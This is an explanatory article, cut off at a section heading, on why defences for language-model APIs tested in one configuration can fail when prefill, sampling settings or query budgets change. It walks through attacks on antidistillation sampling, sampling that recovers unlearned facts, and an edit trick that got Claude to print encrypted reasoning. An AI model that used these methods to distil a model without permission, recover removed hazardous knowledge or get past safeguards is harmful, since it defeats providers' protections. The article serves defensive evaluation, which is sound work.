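# Why a defence tested under one API configuration can fail when one part of the interface changes, and how to test for it

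## What a claim that a defence works depends on

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell access to their language models through an application programming interface, or API. A customer's program sends text to the company's servers and gets text back, while the model stays with the company. Protecting the model largely means controlling what passes through the API. A company can train the model to refuse some requests, filter its answers, alter them so that a competitor learns little from them, or withhold information that the model computes. Each of these is a defence, meaning a measure intended to stop a model or its API from giving an attacker something.

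Researchers test a defence by attacking it and measuring how far they get. They do this through one configuration of the API, with some features on and others off, and the result applies to that configuration. APIs differ between companies and models, and they change from month to month. Customers can also set many of the features separately for each request. A defence that held in testing can fail when a single feature changes.

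### Requests and responses

A request is mostly a list of messages, each labelled with its author. In OpenAI's API reference page *Create chat completion*, a user message holds the question and an assistant message holds an earlier answer from the model. A developer message (a system message on older models) holds the system prompt, the instructions that the model should follow whatever the user writes. A firm that builds a booking assistant on someone else's model puts its rules in the system prompt, where its customers usually can't see them. Someone who calls the API directly writes the system prompt themselves.

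Anthropic's Messages API keeps no memory of a conversation by default, so the customer sends the whole history again with every new question. According to Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, the earlier assistant messages need not come from the model, and customers can write them themselves. If the last message is an assistant message, the model treats it as the beginning of its own answer and continues from where the text stops. Text supplied this way is called a prefill. In Anthropic's example, the customer asks for the Latin for "ant", gives three options and prefills "The answer is (", so the model continues with the letter C. A prefill fixes how the answer starts, which an instruction in the system prompt can't guarantee.

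Claude models up to the 4.5 generation accept a prefill, and later ones return an error. The Chinese developer DeepSeek still offers prefill. The sample request in its *Chat Prefix Completion (Beta)* starts the answer with the marker for a Python code block, to force the model to write code.

The API returns the generated text, a count of the tokens used and a short code for why the model stopped. One of OpenAI's codes means that a content filter removed something. An output filter, often a separate model, checks the answer before the user receives it and can block or cut it. Claude Opus 5.5 has safety classifiers for biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5* states that a declined request returns a normal response with the stop reason "refusal" and the policy area concerned.

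OpenAI's API also lets the customer attach to a request a moderation model that scores or blocks the input and output. This filter can protect a developer's product from its users. It doesn't stop an attacker who holds the API key, because the attacker can send requests without it.

### How the model picks the next token

Models write in tokens, pieces of text that are about four characters long in Google's models. At each step the model computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A standard formula turns the scores into probabilities:

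p(i) = exp(z(i) / T) / Σ exp(z(j) / T)

Here z(i) is the logit of token i, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and T is the temperature. Sampling means drawing a token at random from the distribution. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) uses the example of a sentence that begins "The weather today was cold and". The words "overcast" and "grey" are both likely, "sugary" is very unlikely, and a random number determines which of the likely words is chosen. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, and setting the temperature to 0 has the same effect. Higher temperatures spread the probability more evenly, so unlikely tokens turn up more often.

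Top-k and top-p remove the least probable tokens before one is sampled. Top-k keeps only the k most probable tokens, and top-p keeps the most probable tokens until their probabilities add up to p. In an example from Google's *Content generation parameters*, tokens A, B and C have probabilities of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, so a top-p of 0.5 keeps A and B and drops C. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 then changes the odds between A and B from 3:2 to 9:4, because halving the temperature squares the ratio.

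Some APIs also return token probabilities as logarithms, called logprobs. OpenAI's API returns them for up to 20 of the most likely tokens at each position. In its sample reply to a greeting, the first token is "Hello" with a logprob of −0.317, and the runner-up is "Hi" with −1.319, which correspond to about 73% and 27%. A user who receives only the text would have to send the request many times and count how often the reply starts with "Hi" to estimate the 27%.

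The logit bias parameter lets the user add a number between −100 and 100 to the logit of a chosen token before sampling. In the greeting example, a bias of 1 on "Hi" makes the two words almost equally likely at temperature 1, since their logprobs differ by 1.002. A bias of 100 should force the token, and a bias of −100 should ban it.

### Query budget, data budget and interface profile

*What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai et al., 2026) proposes a way to specify which of these features an attacker has. The paper is about distillation, which is training a smaller "student" model on the answers of a stronger "teacher". Distillation can give a competitor some of the teacher's abilities for a fraction of the cost. Several recent defences alter the teacher's answers to make them poor training material. The paper lists seven evaluations of such defences.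 Six assume an attacker who sends each prompt once, uses no input other than the prompt and receives only text. In the seventh, the attacker also receives logprobs.

They propose stating the threat model, meaning what the attacker can do, as a tuple (Q, D, P). Q is the query budget, the total number of API calls. D is the data budget, the number of distinct prompts the attacker has. They are separate because good prompts are hard to produce at scale, while resending an old prompt takes only another call. If Q is larger than D, the attacker can ask again whenever an answer comes out wrong, but if Q is smaller, the attacker has to choose which prompts to send. Work on the attacker's own machines, such as cleaning up the answers or training the student, is not counted because the provider has no control over it.

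P is the interface profile, and it has three stages:

- Input channels are the ways in which a user can influence the model. Besides the prompt they include the system prompt, the sampling parameters (temperature, top-p, top-k), prefill and the conversation history. Libon and colleagues do not list logit bias, but it belongs here too.
- Provider-side processing is whatever the provider does to the output before the user gets it. Output filters belong here, as does cutting off long answers. So does replacing a model's raw reasoning with a summary, as OpenAI does for its o-series models.
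- Output channels are what comes back: the text, and on some APIs logprobs or a record of the model's intermediate tool calls.

Each feature in the list is an interface component, a design choice the provider can make separately from the others. A configuration is a setting for every component that a test varies or holds fixed, for example "no prefill, temperature 1, logprobs off, output filter on".

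Some steps serve two purposes. Summarising the reasoning, for example, speeds up an application and also keeps the reasoning from people trying to distil the model. Libon and colleagues judge such a step by its effect on the attacker, whatever the provider intended. A tester still has to decide whether the summary is the defence being tested or part of the setting in which another defence has to work, because counting it as both would muddle the result.

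The paper calls the framework defence-agnostic, but the other defences it discusses, watermarks and rate limits, also target distillation. Applying the framework to refusals, content filters or hidden model details extends it beyond the cases the paper discusses. The interface profile needs little change, because a prefill is the same component whatever the attacker wants from it. The budgets fit less well, because a distiller needs good answers to thousands of prompts, whereas someone seeking one forbidden answer may have a D of 1 and care only about how many attempts Q allows. The measure of success also changes, from the student's accuracy to whether a single answer got through.

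### One test gives one value

With these terms, robustness is a function of five things:

R(defence, attacker, Q, D, P)

A higher value of R means better protection. R might be the share of attacks that fail or, for a distillation defence, the accuracy that the student loses. A test fixes all five arguments and estimates R for that combination, with some sampling error. It does not directly measure R at another P. Libon and colleagues warn that a defence "may collapse once a single component is changed", and in their experiment a one-token prefill further weakened a distillation defence.

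A claim that a defence works depends on the attacker, because a defence that stops one method of attack may not stop another. In *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) separated the true risk, which is set by the worst possible input, from the risk measured by testing with particular attacks. They used a different family of attacks to reduce the accuracy of several recently proposed defences to nearly zero. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) describes the same pattern in language models, where defences that withstood a fixed set of attacks failed once attackers optimised against the deployed configuration. A value of R measured with a weak attacker is therefore an upper bound on the value under a better one.

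### Three claims that sound alike

A single test supports only the claim "robust in this configuration". That claim gives one value of R and requires only a full list of the arguments.

To claim that a defence is "robust in the configuration we deploy", a provider needs every component of the tested configuration to match the deployed one. A researcher may have tested the defence on a bare model that takes a prompt and returns text, while the provider runs it behind an API with prefill and a reasoning summary. The provider can fix this mismatch by testing the defence with its own settings. But where customers can choose the temperature or turn on logprobs, "the configuration we deploy" often means little more than the default configuration.

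"Robust in every configuration a user can reach" is much stronger, and it is the claim that matters against an attacker who is free to choose. Such an attacker picks the configuration in which the defence is weakest, so the value to report is a minimum:

R(worst) = min R(defence, attacker, Q, D, P), over every reachable P

A test covers a subset of the reachable configurations, and the minimum over a subset can never be lower than the minimum over the whole set. Suppose a filter stops 90% of attacks in one configuration, 85% in a second and 20% in a third. Someone who tests only the first two will report 85%, but the true minimum is 20%. Sampling error aside, an incomplete test can only overstate worst-case robustness or get it right by luck. *Understanding the Error in Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2021) makes the corresponding point about inputs: a risk measured over only some of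 the allowed inputs underestimates the true risk. In its extreme example, a classifier has a measured risk of 0 and a true risk of 1.

If the defence fails in one reachable configuration, the strong claim that it works in all of them is false. Passing tests can establish that claim only if they cover every reachable configuration or come with an argument that the defence also works in the untested ones. That argument has to allow for components that change each other's effects.

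For six Claude models, among them Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, Anthropic claims that its text watermark is reliable at the default settings but does not claim this for every setting a user can reach. The watermark is a hidden statistical pattern in the model's word choices that helps to identify its text later. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* warns that text from these models may not reliably carry the mark when temperature, top-p or top-k is not at its default. The likely reason is that the mark sits in the random choices between plausible words, and these settings change how the model makes those choices.

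The minimum is taken over the available options, so removing one can only raise it or leave it unchanged, and adding one can only lower it or leave it unchanged. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) record that code written for Claude Haiku 5.5's predecessor can return an error on the newer model if its requests use a prefill or the three sampling parameters. Any weakness that depended on a setting the newer model refuses can't be exploited on that model.

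Providers make some components depend on others, so it takes some care to work out which configurations users can reach. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove temperature, top-p and logprobs from a request unless the reasoning effort is set to "none". GPT-6 Astra doesn't offer "none", so its users cannot get logprobs at all. GPT-6 Luna does, so its users can have logprobs or reasoning but not both. If a defence did badly in a test of Luna with both, it would look weaker than it is, because nobody can use that configuration. The rule that tests can only overstate robustness therefore applies only to configurations that users can reach.

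Two customers of the same model may also have different options. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* describes a change meant to counter distillation. A user could edit the conversation before an encrypted block of reasoning and get Claude to decrypt and print that reasoning. The API now checks for such edits, but on Claude Opus 5.5 the check applies only to accounts created on or after 31 August 2026. A tester with a new account would find this method blocked, while an attacker with an older account could still edit the conversation.

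## How a one-token prefill weakened a defence against distillation

Libon and colleagues tested their framework on antidistillation sampling, a defence that alters a teacher model's answers as it generates them. When they let the attacker begin every answer with the word "First", student models trained on those answers scored about 5 percentage points higher. The attacker was also cleaning up the text and sending extra queries, which had already undone much of the defence. Judging how much the single word contributed requires knowing how the defence chooses its tokens.

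### Training a student on a teacher's answers

Developers routinely use distillation to transfer the skills of large, expensive models to small, cheap ones, according to *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. It becomes an attack when someone distils another company's model without permission.

The procedure is simple. The attacker collects prompts, sends them to the teacher, saves the answers and trains the student to predict the saved answers token by token. Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, write the training loss as

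L = − Σ log P(r(t) | q, r(<t))

where q is a prompt, r(t) is token number t of the teacher's answer, r(<t) is everything in the answer before it, and P is the probability that the student gives to the token. The sum runs over every token of every answer. Training lowers the loss, so the student gives more and more probability to whatever the teacher wrote.

Most of the value to the student is in the reasoning trace, the intermediate steps that the teacher writes before its final answer. A student learns very little about solving word problems from a bare "72", but it learns more from six lines of working that end in 72. Since every token counts towards the loss, the student also learns from any junk in the working. If the provider can change the working while keeping the final answer right, the student learns the wrong things and customers lose little.

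### How antidistillation sampling chooses tokens

*Antidistillation Sampling* (Savani, Trockman and colleagues, 2025) proposed a way to do this during generation. The provider doesn't know which student the attacker will train, so it uses a small model of its own, called the proxy student, as a stand-in.

Before serving any customers, the provider has the teacher solve a set of held-out problems and computes the proxy's loss ℓ on the solutions. The gradient of that loss, g = ∇ℓ(φ), is the direction in which a small change to the proxy's parameters φ raises the loss fastest. The provider then makes two copies of the proxy, one with parameters φ + εg, which is slightly worse at the problems than the original, and one with φ − εg, which is slightly better. Savani and colleagues set ε to 0.01.

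Each time the teacher is about to write a token, both copies process the text so far, and every candidate token y gets a penalty term:

Δ(y) = [log p(y; φ + εg) − log p(y; φ − εg)] / 2ε

The term is positive when the worse copy gives the token a higher probability than the better copy does.

This identifies tokens that harm a student because it estimates how much the proxy's loss on the held-out problems would rise if the proxy trained on token y. A training step of size η on y moves the parameters by η∇log p(y), which changes the loss by about η⟨g, ∇log p(y)⟩. Computing this directly would take a separate gradient for every token in the vocabulary. But the same inner product is the rate at which log p(y) changes when the parameters move along g, so the two copies give an estimate for all tokens at once, without computing any gradients during generation.

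The teacher then samples its next token from

p̃(y) ∝ exp((1/τ) log p(y) + λΔ(y))

Here p(y) is the teacher's own probability, τ is the temperature and λ sets the strength of the defence. Setting λ = 0 gives ordinary temperature sampling. Suppose the worse copy gives a token a probability of 0.012 and the better copy gives it 0.010. Then Δ is log(1.2)/0.02, or about 9.1. At λ = 0.107, a value used again below, the token gets a push of about 0.98.

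Savani and colleagues checked whether the penalty does more than add noise. They shuffled the values of Δ among the tokens and flipped their signs at random, which keeps the size of the disturbance but destroys its direction. The shuffled version was a strong baseline, but they took the comparison as evidence that the direction carries useful information. The student's training curves also support this, since its loss on the altered answers fell during training while its loss on held-out problems rose.

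Dao, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) report in *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* that the defence increased the time to generate a batch of 64 answers on a single H100 graphics processor from 26 to 89 seconds and roughly doubled peak memory.

### Why the push works best where the model is uncertain

Suppose τ = 1 and only two tokens are plausible at a position, and the penalty gives the second token a push of 1 and the first none. Adding 1 inside the exponential multiplies the second token's probability by e, about 2.72, before the two numbers are rescaled to sum to 1.

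If the teacher gives the first token a clear lead, with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the second number grows to 0.27 and rescaling gives about 0.77 and 0.23, so the first token is still more likely. If the probabilities are 0.55 and 0.45, the same push raises the second number to 1.22 and rescaling gives about 0.31 and 0.69, so the second token becomes more likely.

In general, the most likely token changes when the push exceeds log(p₁/p₂)/τ. At τ = 1, that threshold is 2.2 for the confident position and 0.2 for the uncertain one. Because the teacher samples, the push still affects the confident position, where it raises the second token's chance from 10% to 23%. If the teacher had given the top token a 99.9% chance, the same push would have raised the other token's chance from 0.1% to only 0.27%.

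Entropy, H = −Σ p log₂ p, is a common measure of uncertainty. It is 0 bits when one token has all the probability, and for two tokens it peaks at 1 bit when both are equally likely. The confident position above has an entropy of 0.47 bits and the uncertain one 0.99. Lowering the entropy of the teacher's next-token distribution should therefore weaken the defence.

Ullah and Khojasteh (2026), in *ADS-C*, found the same dependence when they adapted the defence to image classifiers, which return a list of class probabilities instead of text. For each image, they computed the value of λ, the penalty's strength, at which the top class changes. They did this by dividing the top class's lead over a rival by the rate at which the penalty shrinks that lead as λ increases. The size of the penalty's effect had almost no correlation with the size of the lead, so the penalty isn't stronger where the classifier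 is more confident. At low strengths (λ below 0.12 on one dataset and 0.30 on another), the defence changed the accuracy of teacher and student by no more than 1 or 2 points.

They then made the classifier's outputs less confident by raising the temperature to 4. On the dataset CIFAR-100, a defence with λ = 0.2 had lowered the student's score by 1.1 points, and at the higher temperature it lowered the score by 17.8. This is good evidence for the mechanism because they changed the confidence directly and left the penalty unchanged. The effect sizes don't carry over to language models, because a classifier's student is given the whole list of probabilities, while a language model's student is usually given one sampled token at a time.

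The formula also implies that the defence should fade away as the user-set temperature τ approaches 0, because the term (1/τ) log p far outweighs the penalty. Savani and colleagues used τ = 0.6 and report that varying it between 0 and 1 made no significant difference. That result is hard to reconcile with the formula near 0, so a provider that lets customers choose the temperature would want to test the defence there.

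### The original result and the second test

Savani and colleagues ran their main experiment on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths word problems. The teacher was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the proxy was Qwen2.5-3B and the student was Llama-3.2-3B, which is from a different model family than the proxy. Any disturbance that makes the teacher worse might also make its student worse, so they compared the defence with raising the temperature until the teacher's accuracy fell by the same amount. When the defence lowered the teacher's accuracy from 90% to 89%, the student's fell from 65% to 56%. Raising the temperature to get the same drop in the teacher's accuracy did not lower the student's.

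Libon and colleagues kept this setup. Their data budget D was 5,231 prompts, which is 70% of GSM8K's training problems. In the original experiment, the provider used the other 30% as its held-out set for computing g, so the defence was prepared on the same kind of question the attacker would ask, which a real provider would have to guess.

They concentrated on settings where the teacher keeps an accuracy of at least 70%, a loss of up to 20 points, because they thought no provider would accept a much larger loss. In their runs this meant λ up to 0.107, and the main results cover five values. At the top of this range, the student lost about 40 points and scored lower than the same model without any distillation.

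The values of λ in the two papers don't match. A sample answer in the original paper comes from a setting with 70.8% teacher accuracy and λ = 0.00357, while Libon and colleagues reach about 70% at a λ thirty times as large. They attribute the difference to fitting their line through different data points. A different scaling of g seems a likelier cause of so large a gap, since doubling g doubles every penalty. Whatever the cause, teacher accuracy is a safer basis than λ for comparing runs.

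The attacker gained one advantage after another:

| Run | Queries (Q) | Repetition deletion | Retries after a wrong answer | Prefill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original test | D | no | none | none |
| Cleaning | D | yes | none | none |
| Resampling | D | yes | up to 1, 2 or 3 | none |
| Larger budget | D to 4D | yes | up to 2 | none |
| Prefill | D to 4D | yes | up to 2 | "First" |

### Cleaning up the text

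Answers from a teacher with this defence often contain obvious junk. In one example, the teacher correctly calculates that Larry spends 72 minutes a day on his dog, then inserts the word "Palest" and writes line after line of "xD". Random tokens tend to appear at the start of an answer and between paragraphs. After the teacher has repeated a token a few times, the same token becomes the most likely continuation, and the loop can run until the answer reaches its maximum length. Dao and colleagues also saw the teacher switch to another language partway through solving a problem written in English.

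Hartman, Choraria and colleagues (2026), in *Hiding in Plain Sight*, argue that such visible damage is itself a weakness, because an attacker who can recognise a spoiled answer can filter it out or ask for another. Libon and colleagues began with a very simple filter called repetition deletion. It goes over each answer three times, shortening any run of five or more identical characters to one, deleting consecutive duplicate lines, and reducing repeated sequences of up to six tokens to a single copy.

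Cleaning the text uses no API calls, so the attacker could have done it under the original assumptions. It raised the student above the undistilled baseline at every λ in the range. Much of the measured protection came from the original attacker's choice to train on the raw text, including the "xD".

The best of the other methods used a separate model, GPT-4o mini, to mark nonsense tokens for deletion. Because this model could only delete tokens, it couldn't add its own knowledge to the training data. Combined with repetition deletion, this method reduced the student's loss to roughly one point for each point the teacher lost. Inserting phrases such as "hmm" and "let me think" achieved little. Deleting tokens to which the student assigned low probability, a form of perplexity filtering, gave worse results than repetition deletion alone. Libon and colleagues used only repetition deletion in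 the rest of their experiments, so a more careful attacker would probably have achieved better results than those they report later.

Dao and colleagues tried another version of perplexity filtering on the same defence, with the same teacher and student but a smaller proxy. They discarded the 20% of answers that the student's base model found least probable:

| Teacher accuracy | Student, no filtering | Student, with filtering |
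|---|---|---|
| 89.7% | 61.0% | 59.6% |
| 84.0% | 55.7% | 56.7% |
| 78.9% | 50.4% | 50.0% |
| 64.8% | 38.6% | 41.3% |

These are single runs, and the filter barely helped. A tester who had tried only this attack might have concluded that cleaning doesn't hurt the defence. In the unfiltered column, the teacher lost 24.9 points between the mildest and the strongest setting, and the student lost 22.4. That is much worse for the defender than the result Libon and colleagues started from, in which the teacher lost 20 and the student 40. The proxy may explain the difference, though the two setups could also differ in other ways.

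Attackers also have options that don't require changing the interface. In *The Distillation Game*, Allouah, Haghifam and colleagues (2026) studied student models that give more weight to the most useful answers. In *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) trained student models further after distillation.

### Sending more queries

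The next change was to retry prompts that had produced a wrong answer. With Q still equal to D, each retry uses a call that could have gone to a new prompt, so the student gets more correct answers but sees fewer questions. Allowing one, two or three retries gave about the same accuracy as allowing none. At this budget, nearly all of the gain came from repetition deletion.

Retrying also requires the attacker to recognise a wrong answer. That is easy with GSM8K, which comes with an answer key, and fairly easy for code that the attacker can run. It would be much harder for legal advice or an essay.

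Libon and colleagues then raised Q in steps to 4D (20,924 calls), with up to two retries per prompt, and student accuracy rose steadily. For the three smallest values of λ, a budget of 2D or more brought the student almost back to the accuracy it reaches under temperature sampling at the same teacher accuracy. Some of the gain came from wider coverage, because with two retries per prompt the attacker gets through the whole list of prompts only at 3D and above. At a λ well beyond the range a provider would accept, extra queries made little difference because the teacher seldom produced a clean answer.

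Attackers can easily reach budgets of this size. Ullah and Khojasteh cite a distillation campaign against Claude, disclosed by Anthropic, with more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That is roughly 670 exchanges per account, so about 31 such accounts would cover the largest budget in the experiment.

Libon and colleagues propose a way to derive Q from the defence instead of choosing it arbitrarily, and call the result the matched-utility budget. A defence that damages answers also damages them for honest users, who then have to ask again. The budget is D multiplied by the average number of calls an honest user needs to get a correct answer. If the teacher has a 75% chance of solving any problem on each call, the average is 1/0.75, or 1.33, and the budget is about 6,975 calls. If it always solves half of the problems and has a 50% chance on the other half,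 its accuracy is still 75%, but the average rises to 1.5 and the budget to about 7,847.

The argument for this budget is that a provider can't block an attacker who retries only as often as an honest customer without also blocking honest customers. A stronger defence forces more retries and so justifies a larger budget.

With the matched-utility budget, the student recovered almost completely at the higher values of λ. Libon and colleagues interpolated this result from the budgets they had tested and did not run it separately. Their estimate of the number of retries is also too low, because it leaves out problems that the teacher failed to solve in 16 attempts. Those were fewer than 10% of problems in the main range, but 33% at λ = 0.182, which was too many for a usable estimate.

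As a check, the researchers gave the same kind of retry budget to an attacker facing ordinary temperature sampling, and the retries made almost no difference. So they undo something specific to the defence rather than simply providing better training data.

The matched-utility budget suits customers who can check results, such as programmers, better than it suits the average honest customer. Someone who asks a question because they don't know the answer often can't tell that the reply is wrong, so they won't ask again.

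### Starting the answer with "First"

Until then, the attacker could only send a prompt and read the text that came back. Libon and colleagues then added prefill, starting every answer with the single token "First". They kept the prompts, budgets, cleaning and retries the same.

Student accuracy rose by about 5 percentage points at every budget. At the larger budgets, it came close to its temperature-sampling level across the whole range of λ, including the higher values where it had fallen short with a fixed budget and no prefill.

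In one example, Alexis had $200 for clothes, bought five items with known prices and a pair of shoes, and has $16 left. Without the prefill, the teacher adds the five prices incorrectly, subtracts $16 from that total and gives $129 as the price of the shoes, amid fragments such as "äsiäzi". With the prefill, it begins "First, Alexis's total budget is $200", adds the prices correctly to $143 and gets the right price for the shoes, $41. The word "Werner" still appears in odd places, so the defence was still active, but it no longer disrupted the calculation.

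Their explanation is the one the two-token example suggests. They measured the teacher's entropy at each position and found that the defence changed the most probable token more often where entropy was high. When the answer was prefilled with "First", the median entropy over the rest of the answer was lower at every value of λ, and the defence changed the most probable token at a smaller share of positions. The answers stayed closer to what the teacher would have written without the defence, and more of them were correct.

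These measurements fit the explanation, but they don't rule out a simpler one. The defence often puts junk at the very start of an answer, as in "stampedTina makes $18.00 per hour", and a prefill takes up that position. Since each token the teacher generates depends on the earlier ones, a clean first word could lead to cleaner text, which might partly account for the lower entropy. Prefilling with a range of openings, including sensible ones that leave the teacher's next-token entropy high, would help to separate the two explanations.

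### How much of the recovery the prefill explains

The comparison behind the 5 points is fair because only the prefill differs between the two sides. It measures how much a prefill helps an attacker who already deletes repeated text and resamples wrong answers, not the attacker in the original test, who sent each prompt once and trained on whatever came back. Every prefill run that Libon and colleagues report included both steps, so they give no comparison of the prefill alone with the original result.

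That missing figure could be higher or lower than 5. A prefill prevents some of the bad answers that retries would replace, so without retries there would be more for it to prevent. But a prefilled answer can still end in a page of "xD", and without cleaning the student would train on all of it. Measuring the figure would take 5,231 calls and one trained student for each value of λ. A second set of runs, with prefill and cleaning but no retries, would show how much the effects of prefill and retries overlap.

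Libon and colleagues write that a single-token prefill "neutralizes ADS across the entire high-utility regime". This describes the complete attack at its larger budgets reasonably well, but it overstates the effect of the prefill alone. Where the student had originally lost about 40 points, the prefill recovered 5, around an eighth of the damage. For the weaker settings of the defence, extra queries had already closed most of the gap.

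The 5 points still matter to a provider because the attacker gains them without making additional calls, through an ordinary feature that honest customers use. The prefill helps those customers too. At λ = 0.126, the teacher solved 93% of problems within 16 attempts when the answer began with "First", and less than 90% when it didn't.

### How far the result reaches

The experiment tested one defence on one dataset with one student, and changed one part of the interface. Savani and colleagues had also tested their defence on the harder maths problems of MATH, on the general-knowledge questions of MMLU, and with other combinations of models, but the prefill has not yet been tested as widely. "First" is a natural way to begin a worked solution to a school maths problem, but there may be no equally good opening for a history question or a piece of code.

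Libon and colleagues expect any input that lowers the teacher's entropy to weaken the defence in a similar way. That follows from the mechanism, but they tested only the prefill. They also left the provider's processing out of the experiment. If a provider returned a summary of the teacher's reasoning, the student would train on different text, and both the defence and the prefill could have different effects.

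Other defences against distillation need their own tests because they work differently. Hartman and colleagues delete influential sentences after the teacher has finished writing, and Ma and colleagues have a second model rewrite the finished working. Neither method depends on the teacher's uncertainty about its next token, so the entropy explanation gives no reason to expect a prefill to weaken them. Repetition deletion may not carry over to other defences either. *Antidistillation is Cheap* (2026) describes a defence that changes the style of the teacher's answers, and students trained on those answers remained weak even after a paraphrasing model had reworded them.

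The adapter that Dao and colleagues propose is more likely to have this weakness. They train a small add-on to change the teacher's token probabilities, and the training puts more weight on positions where the proxy student is uncertain. If a prefill makes the continuation easier to predict, it could weaken this defence for much the same reason. Their adaptive attack was perplexity filtering, so their results don't show whether a prefill would have this effect.

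## Decoding settings and serving changes: when removed knowledge returns

Starting an answer with "First" weakened a defence by making the teacher more certain of its next token. Unlearning, which trains a model to lose chosen information, can instead fail when the model's output becomes more random. An unlearned model may reveal none of the information while it always picks its most likely token, then reveal it once a user turns on sampling.

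### How unlearning works and how researchers test it

A developer may need to remove private data, copyrighted text or knowledge of biological weapons from a finished model. Training a new model without the material costs too much, so developers train the old one a little further. They use a forget set, which holds the material to remove, and a retain set, which stands for everything the model should keep. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction*, write the objective as

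L(θ) = L(retain) − λ L(forget)

Each loss on the right measures how badly a model with parameters θ predicts its corresponding set, and λ controls the balance between them. Training lowers the total, so the model gets worse at the forget set and stays good at the rest. GradDiff trains the model this way. Negative preference optimisation (NPO) is gentler because it compares the model with its original version and trains less strongly against text that has already become much less likely.

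Researchers test unlearning by asking the model questions about the forget set and checking its answers, nearly always with greedy decoding. Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025) explain in *Leak@k* that greedy decoding is used because its answers are reproducible and make methods easy to compare. But if unlearning has only moved the right answer from most likely to second most likely, the model passes the test, even though a user who samples will still get that answer some of the time.

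The first token or two matter most. One test question asks what a practical driving test costs in Northern Ireland, and the model was meant to forget the answer, £45.50. After the pound sign, the unlearned model gave "4" a probability of about 18%, so greedy decoding would normally not choose it. Once the model had written "£45.5", it gave the final "0" a probability of 86%. These are averages over only two samples, but they fit the usual behaviour of language models, where each token narrows down the next. An attacker needs the model to sample an unlikely token only at the start, and a prefill that supplied the first digit should make even that unnecessary.

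### Counting the worst of k answers

Suppose 2% of the sampled answers to a question leak. Greedy decoding may give the same harmless answer every time. Someone who samples 64 answers gets at least one leak with probability

1 − 0.98⁶⁴ ≈ 0.73

Reisizadeh and colleagues built their measure on this calculation. They score each answer from 0 (no leak) to 1 (full leak) and define leak@k as the expected value of the highest score among k independent answers:

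leak@k = E[max(S₁, …, S_k)]

For an attacker with a single question, k is the query budget Q.

The obvious way to estimate leak@k is to draw k answers and take the highest score. That is right on average but noisy. They draw a larger number n instead, 200 in the experiments. If c of the n answers leak and the scores are all 0 or 1, the estimate is

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k answers that contain no leak. Each group is a fair set of k independent draws, so the average over all groups is an unbiased estimate, with less noise than any one group gives. For graded scores, sorted from lowest to highest with s(0) = 0, the formula becomes

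Σ (s(j) − s(j−1)) × [1 − C(j − 1, k) / C(n, k)], summed over j = 1 to n

With n = 200, c = 4 and k = 64, the first formula gives 79%. This is higher than 73% because a true rate of 2% produces four leaks in 200 only on average. Other runs might contain two or seven leaks, and the estimates average 73% over many runs.

A plain average over the samples would hide these changes. On one benchmark, NPO leaked on 19.0% of questions under greedy decoding and in 20.5% of sampled answers. These averages are close because two opposite shifts almost cancelled out. Questions that were safe under greedy decoding leaked in 10.7% of sampled answers, while questions that leaked under greedy decoding did so in only 62.4%.

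### What sampling brought back

Reisizadeh and colleagues tested unlearned models on three benchmarks. TOFU has questions about invented authors, 20 of whom the model should forget. MUSE-News uses BBC articles, and WMDP has multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology. The models were small, with 1 to 7 billion parameters. They set temperature and top-p to values between 0 and 1.

The table shows leak@k percentages for TOFU, with both settings at 1. A second language model classified each answer by whether it contained the forgotten fact.

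| Model | k = 1 | k = 16 | k = 128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, before unlearning | 28.8 | 72.3 | 88.6 |
| GradDiff | 26.1 | 65.3 | 83.5 |
| NPO | 20.6 | 55.8 | 74.5 |
| Retrained without the forget set | 16.9 | 44.7 | 62.2 |
| BLUR-NPO | 10.9 | 37.3 | 55.2 |
| LoUK | 4.9 | 28.8 | 60.2 |
| PMC | 1.0 | 7.0 | 14.9 |
| RULE | 0.1 | 1.1 | 4.1 |

Leakage rises steeply with k for nearly every method. It rises further on MUSE-News, where NPO's leakage goes from 23% at k = 1 to 94% at k = 128.

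The retrained model never saw the forget set, yet with 128 tries it "leaks" on 62% of the questions, presumably because many answers, such as an author's genre, are easy to guess. NPO's leak rate was 10.7 percentage points higher than the retrained model's under greedy decoding and 12.3 points higher at k = 128. Much of the rise with k therefore consists of guesses that any model would eventually make. The claim in the paper's subtitle that unlearning "does not make LLMs forget" is too strong a reading of these averages. The danger is more serious for facts that nobody could guess, such as a phone number, and a benchmark made up of those would be a better test.

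Top-p mattered more than temperature. Leakage on TOFU hardly grew with k when top-p was 0.2, even at temperature 1, but it did grow when top-p was 1, even at temperature 0.2. This is because, at a top-p of 0.2, the most likely token is the only one kept whenever its probability is at least 20%, and temperature then makes no difference. A tester who kept top-p at 0.2 and raised only the temperature would have concluded that decoding settings don't matter.

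On WMDP, a method called RMU leaked more as sampling became more random, but NPO's accuracy stayed at 26% in every configuration, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options. NPO had damaged the model, which often wrote gibberish and chose "Sorry, I don't know the answer" 94% of the time when that was added as an option.

### The order of the methods mostly survives

Reisizadeh and colleagues found that methods ranked nearly the same under greedy decoding and at every temperature, top-p and k. A change in one component can therefore alter how much protection defences give without changing their ranking. A developer could rely on the greedy test, which takes little compute, to choose between GradDiff and NPO, but not to estimate how often the chosen model leaks to someone who asks repeatedly.

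Some exceptions can affect which method to choose. LoUK leaks less than half as often as BLUR-NPO at k = 1 but more often at k = 128. Someone who tested with single samples would pick LoUK, which would be the worse of the two against an attacker who samples many times.

### Training against the sampled leaks

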